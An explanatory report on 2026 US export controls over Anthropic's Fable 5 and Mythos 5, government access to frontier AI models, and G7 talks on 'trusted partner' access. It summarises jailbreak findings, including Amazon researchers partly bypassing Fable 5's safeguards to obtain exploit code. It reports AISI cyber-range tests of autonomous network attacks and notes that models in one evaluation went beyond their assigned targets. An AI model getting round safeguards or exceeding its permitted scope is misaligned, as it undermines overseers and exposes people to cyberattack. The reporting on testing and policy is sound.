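# Cybersecurity cooperation between governments and access to frontier AI models

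## What does it mean for one country to share an AI model with another?

At the Group of Seven (G7) summit in Evian-les-Bains on 17 June 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked the United States not to keep its most advanced artificial intelligence to itself. According to SecurityWeek, he said the relevant agencies "must first cooperate" so that governments could deal with each other smoothly on security and cybersecurity.

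Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They answer questions and write computer code, and the newest ones can work on a task for hours without help, running programs and acting on the results. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the American companies whose models allies most want, keep the weights of their strongest systems private and sell hosted access. The customer sends a request over a network, computers the developer controls generate the answer, and the developer can log the exchange, limit it or cut it off.

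The models belong to companies, so a government that "shares" one usually has nothing of its own to hand over. It can only permit or forbid a company on its soil to serve another government or that government's firms. Five days before Macron spoke, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Evian, the G7 leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). An unnamed source in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* said those partners could be countries or companies. An agreement between two governments might therefore amount to letting a French bank's security team log in to an American company's service.

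This kind of access requires the consent of both the company and its home government. Governments can directly share some things other than the model with each other, such as the results of their own tests and warnings about attacks.

### From test results to the weights

Officials speak of "trusted partners" and "preview access", but neither term specifies what the recipient may do with a model. Louise Marie Hurel makes this criticism in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, and treats both terms as political labels used in place of technical ones. Technically, forms of access differ in what the recipient can do, what the supplier can still see and stop, and what neither can take back afterwards.

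A government may receive only findings about a model, without being able to use it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and publishes many of its results. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, is opening its expertise to other countries, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported in late 2026. A government can use the results to warn its companies and decide whether to ask for more, but not to find flaws in its own systems. The supplier has no use of the model to monitor, but a sufficiently detailed report may describe a working attack, and the supplier cannot take that information back.

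With ordinary hosted access, the recipient uses the model as any paying customer does, with its safeguards in place. These are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. The supplier can see what the recipient asks. It can close one account or cut off every foreign customer overnight, as happened to Anthropic's users in June, but it cannot take back answers that a customer has already saved.

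Users can also bypass safeguards with jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests that the safeguards should block. By December 2025, AISI had found some way around the protections of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A universal jailbreak, which defeats all of a model's safety rules, had taken AISI's testers minutes on earlier models and took several hours on later ones. Several hours of expert work is very little for an intelligence service, though it will deter an amateur.

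The same safeguards get in the way of honest users. A security team testing whether an intruder could break into its own network has to ask for exactly what the filters are meant to block. Developers respond by giving vetted customers access to models, or versions of models, that do more. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations its restricted Mythos models for defensive security work, and OpenAI runs tiers such as Trusted Access for Cyber. The supplier can still log use and cut off access, but it gives up some of the automatic blocking and relies on having chosen the right customers and on noticing misuse after it starts. Anyone who steals one of these accounts also gets the relaxed model. Even if the account is later closed, the customer still knows the flaws it has found and has the attack code the model wrote for it.

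Pre-release testing gives a government body or an outside evaluator access to the model before launch, to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The developer can allow this without handing over the weights. Testers may need the safeguards turned off entirely, as AISI had them for its cyber tests of December 2026, so they can see the model's full ability before almost anyone else. But they get less than a Glasswing customer in another respect, because their access is brief (thirty days under the US executive order of 2 June 2026) and is used for measurement, not to repair systems such as hospital networks. Hurel also warns against treating early access as better access, because developers themselves concede that many of their pre-launch evaluations are harmless stand-ins for real operations and that benchmark scores are a poor guide to a model's value in real operations.

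The supplier can end such a test, but it may depend on the tester to find out what happened. In an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, models from two developers went beyond the targets AISI had set. OpenAI says AISI told it about this on 3 August. Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester also keeps whatever it learns, including any new method of attack.

A defence ministry may not want to send its network diagrams to a foreign company. The developer can instead install a copy of the model on the ministry's own machines, sealed so that the ministry can use the model but cannot read its weights. The ministry's secrets and the record of its requests then stay on those machines, and the developer sees only what the ministry chooses to report. The developer can withhold updates, but it can stop the copy from running only by means it built in beforehand, such as a licence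 that expires or hardware that needs a fresh key. If someone breaks the seal and extracts the weights, the developer cannot undo the leak.

A country that receives the weights themselves can run the model, copy it, train it further and strip out its safeguards without the supplier seeing any of this. The supplier may be able to sue under a contract, but it cannot recall the file. Some developers accept this loss of control by publishing their weights. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, on AISI's set of 70 cyber tasks. The article put GLM-5.2 about four months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months in early 2025. AISI cautions that this comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that came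 after February.

For a supplier, the main distinction is whether the developer hosts the model or the recipient installs a copy. If the developer hosts it, the supplier can cut off a customer it was wrong to trust, limiting the loss to what that customer has already taken. Once a copy is in another country, the supplier's control depends on the recipient's physical security, staff and networks. The ability to cut off access reassures a supplier such as the United States, but it can leave a recipient such as France without a tool it has come to need.

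### Who is asking

Hurel distinguishes three groups within a country that seek access to a model. Governments want to see and assess it, preferably early. Independent evaluators want to check the developer's claims about safety and security. For example, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security company Irregular measured an OpenAI model's skill at cyberattacks. Cyber defenders, the security researchers and companies that look for flaws in their own systems, want to use the model rather than study it.

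Evaluators and defenders need different kinds of access. An evaluator can finish in a few weeks but needs the model with few restrictions, and probably needs more access as models grow more sophisticated, as Hurel and her colleagues found in their own research. How much access is enough remains unsettled. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate access" but does not define the term. A defender needs access for many staff, and needs it to last because its software changes every week. Hurel reports that some security researchers do not know what kind of access a developer has given them.

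The groups also overlap. AISI is a government body that evaluates models, and a national cybersecurity agency that protects its own networks is both a government body and a defender. This makes a sentence such as "the United States gave an ally access" hard to interpret. An ally's testing institute can have the model for a month while the country's electricity companies have no access, and the reverse is just as possible.

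### Why skill at hacking makes access sensitive

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider make the program do things its owner never intended. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

Attackers and defenders search for software flaws in the same way. They read the code or probe the running program, guess where it mishandles an input, and build an input to test the guess. If the guess is right, they write an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to gain some control. Their work differs only after that. A defender uses the exploit to prove that the flaw is real and judge how urgent the repair is, and tells the software's maker, while an attacker keeps the flaw secret and uses the exploit to break in.

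For a long time, both attackers and defenders were held back because few people could find software vulnerabilities. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, points out that the work was slow, manual and expensive. Yet a single vulnerability could cause enormous damage. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks both exploited software flaws, and in 2021 a flaw in the widely used component Log4j put millions of systems at risk overnight. According to IAPS, Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, made its largest advance in discovering unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that such models can both strengthen defences and enable attacks at a new speed and scale. A month later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find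 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

An AI developer that receives a request for an exploit can't tell from the request how the exploit will be used. It therefore asks who the customer is, which easily leads to asking which country the customer comes from. The stakes are higher when countries use the same software, because a flaw that a French engineer finds in a widely used operating system also exists on computers in American government agencies and banks.

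### What the tests have measured

AISI has measured this skill since 2023. Its best-known test is a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 machines that a model tries to take over. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

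AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also solved a second range, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This is awkward for a government that relies on someone else's test results, because its companies may end up using a stronger version than the one tested.

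Both ranges were easy targets. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, the usual defensive software was missing, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

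AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The models had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the fictional company's research division. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

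Zero Energy also left out a good deal, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) has the fullest list. The range ran automated protection software on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to intrusions. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The range had no real users, cloud services or ageing equipment. A wrongly configured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the test shows little about how they would get in from outside. Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra separately, found that it could consistently exploit serious flaws in various targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. That finding is compatible with AISI's result, because AISI's range lacked some protections.

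Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. He does not take the December result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also expects models with comparable skills to be openly released during 2027. If he is right, an ally that is refused a model like Astra will be able to download a comparable one within about a year, and so will everyone else.

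## How did the United States come to control foreign access in 2026?

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking American developers to voluntarily show the government their strongest models before releasing them. The order does not mention allies or foreign governments. Ten days later, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export law to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models it had already released. The Commerce Department had never applied export controls to the use of an AI model.

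### The executive order of 2 June

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defence of American computers. Agencies are to protect their own networks, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, and form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Only the third section covers the release of new models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a way to test models and a framework for seeing them early.

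The tests form a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the process is secret, a foreign government cannot work out for itself which models will be covered.

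Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also jointly choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

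In the order, the 30 days are those before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, gives the same interpretation. News reports often wrongly describe them as the days before a model's public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. BGR adds that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

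Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected partner companies on 1 October. The government could have it from 1 September. The public might get it in November, next year, or never, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. An ally that is not among the partners could therefore wait far longer than a month. The order also leaves open whether a partner can be foreign.

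The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The disclaimer rules out that reading, but it only stops officials from citing this section as their authority for a licence. A standard clause near the end of the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws, one of which Lutnick would soon use.

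### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

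Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The White House learned of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration says the company did not take the concern seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

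Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models to any country or any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

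Americans also lost access, although the letter did not require this, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately. Account records show who pays for a model, but not necessarily who uses it. A firm in Ohio may employ a Canadian engineer, and its software may automatically send requests to the model on behalf of staff in several countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies about such indirect use in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

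Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although Anthropic conceded that somebody probably would. It had planned to ensure that any jailbreak was either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government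 held every developer to the letter's standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute and through a fair and open process.

### Can use of a hosted model be an export?

Export-control law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. "Technology" includes information, so emailing a design abroad can be an export. Showing the design to a foreign national inside the United States can also be one. If a chip company in California lets an Indian engineer there study a controlled design, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Lutnick's letter expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

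Exporters usually check whether an item needs a licence by looking it up in published rules. Commerce can also notify a single company that particular transactions need one, by sending what is known as an "is informed" letter, as Lutnick did. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in his letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before. The second is the department's own regulations, which let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

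It is uncertain whether either ground covers hosted access, since customers of Fable 5 receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote use, and Mayer Brown reasons that the bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

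The government could reply that the model's answers do travel to the customer, and that an answer can contain working attack code. Mayer Brown mentions a similar reading, in which the bureau was targeting the models' offensive output and not claiming authority over AI models in general. This reading makes better sense of the letter, but it does not explain why Lutnick needed to stop a Canadian from using Fable 5 for harmless work such as drafting a contract.

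The lawyers also question whether the law covers models. Controlled technology is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter does not identify any such item. In January 2025 the previous administration issued a rule extending controls to model weights, which the Trump administration decided not to enforce. A control on the model itself, rather than its weights, would be the first of its kind.

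Lutnick also relied on the rule on military intelligence, which names particular countries, to require licences for the whole world. There is some logic to this because of the risk of diversion, where an item goes to a permitted customer and ends up with a forbidden one. A user in Paris can forward an answer to Moscow. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for its worry, but finds no precedent for a control on every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The same logic would also justify worldwide licences for almost any useful software.

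On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which the Office of Representative Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology, and whether it had tested competing models against the same standard. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

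### How access came back

Lutnick first relaxed the controls on Friday 26 June, when he wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence. He listed these partners in an annex, which named roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to Quartz (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use the model, but a French company still could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. According to Axios, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

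The letter of 26 June used "trusted partners" in a different sense from the executive order. Under the order, the developer takes part voluntarily and chooses the partners together with the government. The letter applied the term to those on a Commerce list, and serving anyone else abroad without a licence risked prosecution.

OpenAI was in a similar position, though it faced no export order. On the same day, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and the general launch followed on 9 July.

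On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His letter records three commitments by Anthropic, which the law firm Spencer Fane describes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would search for security risks and deal with those it found, cooperate with officials on rules and standards for releasing both its existing models and later ones, and report malicious activity to them. Their detailed terms are secret. Lutnick kept the power to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter contains no criteria for a new control and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

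Anthropic gave more detail in its own account, published the same day. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming work. The company promised designated government bodies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also promised to warn officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

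All of these conditions concerned only Anthropic and the US government. Neither Anthropic's post nor the published accounts of the letter mention anything a foreign government had to do, such as securing its networks or signing an agreement. Users in Paris and Tokyo regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July because Anthropic had satisfied a US department.

Mythos 5 was slower to return. The licence requirement no longer applied, but on 30 June Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over the rest of Project Glasswing, including its international members. The government evidently still influenced access when no order was in force. Anthropic had just lost its two best products for 18 days and knew that Commerce could repeat the measure, so it had good reason to consult the government before widening access.

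### Was the directive justified?

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or another country of concern would get hold of the models. There is a serious argument for this concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only safeguards keep the public from using skills that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release. If Amazon's researchers could partly bypass those safeguards within days, a well-funded intelligence service might get further, and nobody can recall an exploit once the model has written it. Suspending the service before investigating loses money and goodwill, but a developer can switch a hosted model back on. Officials presented the suspension as temporary. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

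When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration of an exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small and cheap models. If these results are right, this jailbreak would have given a Chinese intelligence officer nothing that a Chinese model did not already offer.

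Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but many outsiders also thought the order was a mistake. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported that more than 100 security experts and company leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Anthropic also states that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department needs to explain why it ordered the shutdown while the old safeguards were in place. Based on public information, Amazon's finding looks too small to justify a worldwide ban, but the general worry about a worse jailbreak is reasonable, and Anthropic shares it.

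The trouble arose partly because the government and Anthropic had no common scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models holds.

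The process is open to criticism whoever was right about the jailbreak. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce imposed and lifted the controls through private letters to one company, with no notice to the customers whose businesses stopped. It argues that the threat of another letter makes the supposedly voluntary review coercive. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile" and argues that it undercuts safety and governance worldwide. Allies had no criteria to meet, nobody to appeal to, and no way to know on Thursday that their companies would lose the model on Friday.

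Some critics had another reason to be suspicious of the June directive. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that this was illegal punishment for the company's criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling concerned the Pentagon's measures and does not show that Commerce acted from the same motive in June. A week after the directive, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a threat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

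### The unpublished framework

The framework that Trump ordered in June was supposed to replace this kind of improvisation. The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August, officials went through the plan in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini could not establish whether the text they discussed was final.

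One detail that became public is that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Such an exemption spares small developers a review, but it would also exclude from the scheme some of the models that a supplier can never switch off.

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by rules that are secret and voluntary. There is a case for keeping the list of cyber tests secret, because publishing it would help developers train their models specifically to pass them and might show attackers what the NSA considers dangerous. These reasons do not obviously apply to the timetable or the rules for choosing partners.

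The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He could not determine, among other things, whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That question particularly concerns Britain after a request to withhold models from AISI.

The administration has put its public efforts into a separate scheme. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials and the signatories agreed on 3 December that each company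 would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. None of these steps gives foreign governments a procedure for requesting access.

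## What did Macron ask for, and does his argument hold?

Allied governments had tried to get such a procedure in June. The G7 summit in Evian opened on 15 June, three days after Howard Lutnick cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter. Lutnick attended the summit, and several delegates talked to him around the opening dinner about an exception for "trusted partners".

### The talks with Lutnick

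Nearly everything public about these conversations comes from anonymous diplomats. Three of them described to Reuters a scheme that would exempt a limited number of partners from the ban on foreign users (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The allies brought the idea to Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

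A diplomat gave Bloomberg the most detailed account of how the scheme might work, which Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* relays. In this version, governments and national cybersecurity authorities would check interested organisations in advance for national security risks. Cyber-defence bodies might also confirm that an approved organisation had set the technology up properly. A French bank that wanted Mythos 5 might then have to satisfy ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, before Anthropic could serve it. This is one anonymous account of an unfinished proposal, but it connects the scheme to Macron's remark that agencies must cooperate first more closely than anything else on record.

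The White House committed to very little. An official said that Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on the security concerns about Anthropic's model, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Washington turned down a separate exemption for Britain, which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had sought directly. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that several delegations took his failure as a reason to negotiate as a group. Diplomats told The National that the talks were "delicate and evolving".

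### The lunch and Macron's press conference

On Wednesday 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were there, along with the heads of smaller companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that European use of the best models was in Europe and America's "mutual interest" because they rely on each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, Japan Today reports. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said before the meeting that he hoped for close coordination with Washington and that the technology's potential "should be available for all countries". Diplomats had asked Lutnick for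 much less, with access for only a limited number of partners. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, also wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so that they could protect their critical infrastructure.

The American executives sided with the allies, as might be expected of companies with customers abroad. Amodei asked the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment. Altman and Hassabis supported providing cyber-defence tools to all the countries present, according to Clubic, and all three wanted the United States to lead the cooperation. Altman also proposed an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. Governments could compare findings there, but the forum as he described it would not give them access to any model.

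In his opening statement to the press after the lunch, Macron said that governments had to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten their cybersecurity. He added that the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He wanted a "platform" on which several democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about the models' effects on security. The French embassy in London published the statement in English as *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026).

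When a reporter asked whether France and the other members had asked Trump to allow access to Anthropic's latest models, Macron said he had made a forceful plea. He argued that sharing was in America's own interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the danger of these models, but he called their reaction, the June directive, "strictly nationalist". Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats* quotes him in French as calling the reaction "en quelque sorte" (in a way) strictly nationalist, a hedge missing from the English reports.

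Macron then said, in the English version that SecurityWeek carried, that "our relevant agencies must first cooperate" so that in security and cybersecurity "we have a smooth government-to-government relationship". The French text in Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* (2026) has "déjà" where the English has "first". "Déjà" usually means "already", but in spoken French it can also mean "for a start". "First" sounds more like a strict order of events than "déjà" does.

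### What the leaders agreed

The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, none of them devoted to AI models. The main passage on frontier AI is a paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), a statement mostly about trade, energy and economic imbalances. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further with financial supervisors and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encouraged "further dialogue" between cybersecurity agencies and the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

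The paragraph includes nothing about trusted partners or access to models, and it sets no deadline. All seven governments, including the American one, did endorse more contact between cybersecurity agencies, which is part of what Macron asked for. John Kirton of the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks the summits, found that members had kept 91% of the digital commitments they made in 2025, and the United States 84% (*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026)). Those rates are high, but encouraging dialogue is a small commitment that a government can keep by holding a few meetings.

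Macron told the press that the platform for common standards was "exactly what we have agreed upon" and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. Raphaël Bitter of the G7 Research Group reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) that the leaders unanimously agreed at Evian to share data and to have impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. But the platform does not appear in the growth statement. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, gave a vaguer account of the lunch, recalling "a number of proposals" and a consensus that "we need something".

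### Three meanings of "trusted partner"

Washington used the phrase "trusted partners" in two documents that June, and diplomats used it in Evian for something else.

| | Executive order, 2 June | G7 talks, 15 to 17 June | Commerce letter, 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be a partner | Not defined; the order does not mention foreigners | Countries or companies outside the United States | Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies on a list |
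| Who chooses | The developer and the US government together | Never settled; perhaps governments and their cybersecurity authorities | The Commerce Department |
| What a partner gets | A covered frontier model before its wider release | An exemption from the ban on foreign users | Mythos 5 without an export licence |
| What became of it | A voluntary framework with an unpublished text | No formal scheme publicly known | Unnecessary after 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the controls |

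A French bank's access would differ under the three arrangements. The Commerce letter left it out. Under the executive order, Anthropic and the US government might choose the bank as an early user, if the order allows foreign partners at all. Under the G7 idea, the bank might qualify because ANSSI had vetted it, or because France as a whole counted as a partner.

When an official says that allies will be "trusted partners", this could mean that they would get a model early, that they would get it at all, or only that they would have less paperwork. All three need Washington's agreement, and Clubic expected that even under a G7 scheme Washington would define the status and could revoke it on its own.

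### What became of the G7 scheme

Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress on access in the coming weeks. Access widened on 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls rather than exempting trusted partners from them. Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5 and was still consulting Washington about foreign users, so the allies had reason to keep asking for access, though their request was less urgent.

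The summit also did not secure allies a general right to be treated as trusted partners. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted with the most advanced AI only in some cases. The European Union and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, but the White House continued to restrict their access to frontier models. A month after the summit, Bitter still described the trusted-partner programme as a "reported" initiative.

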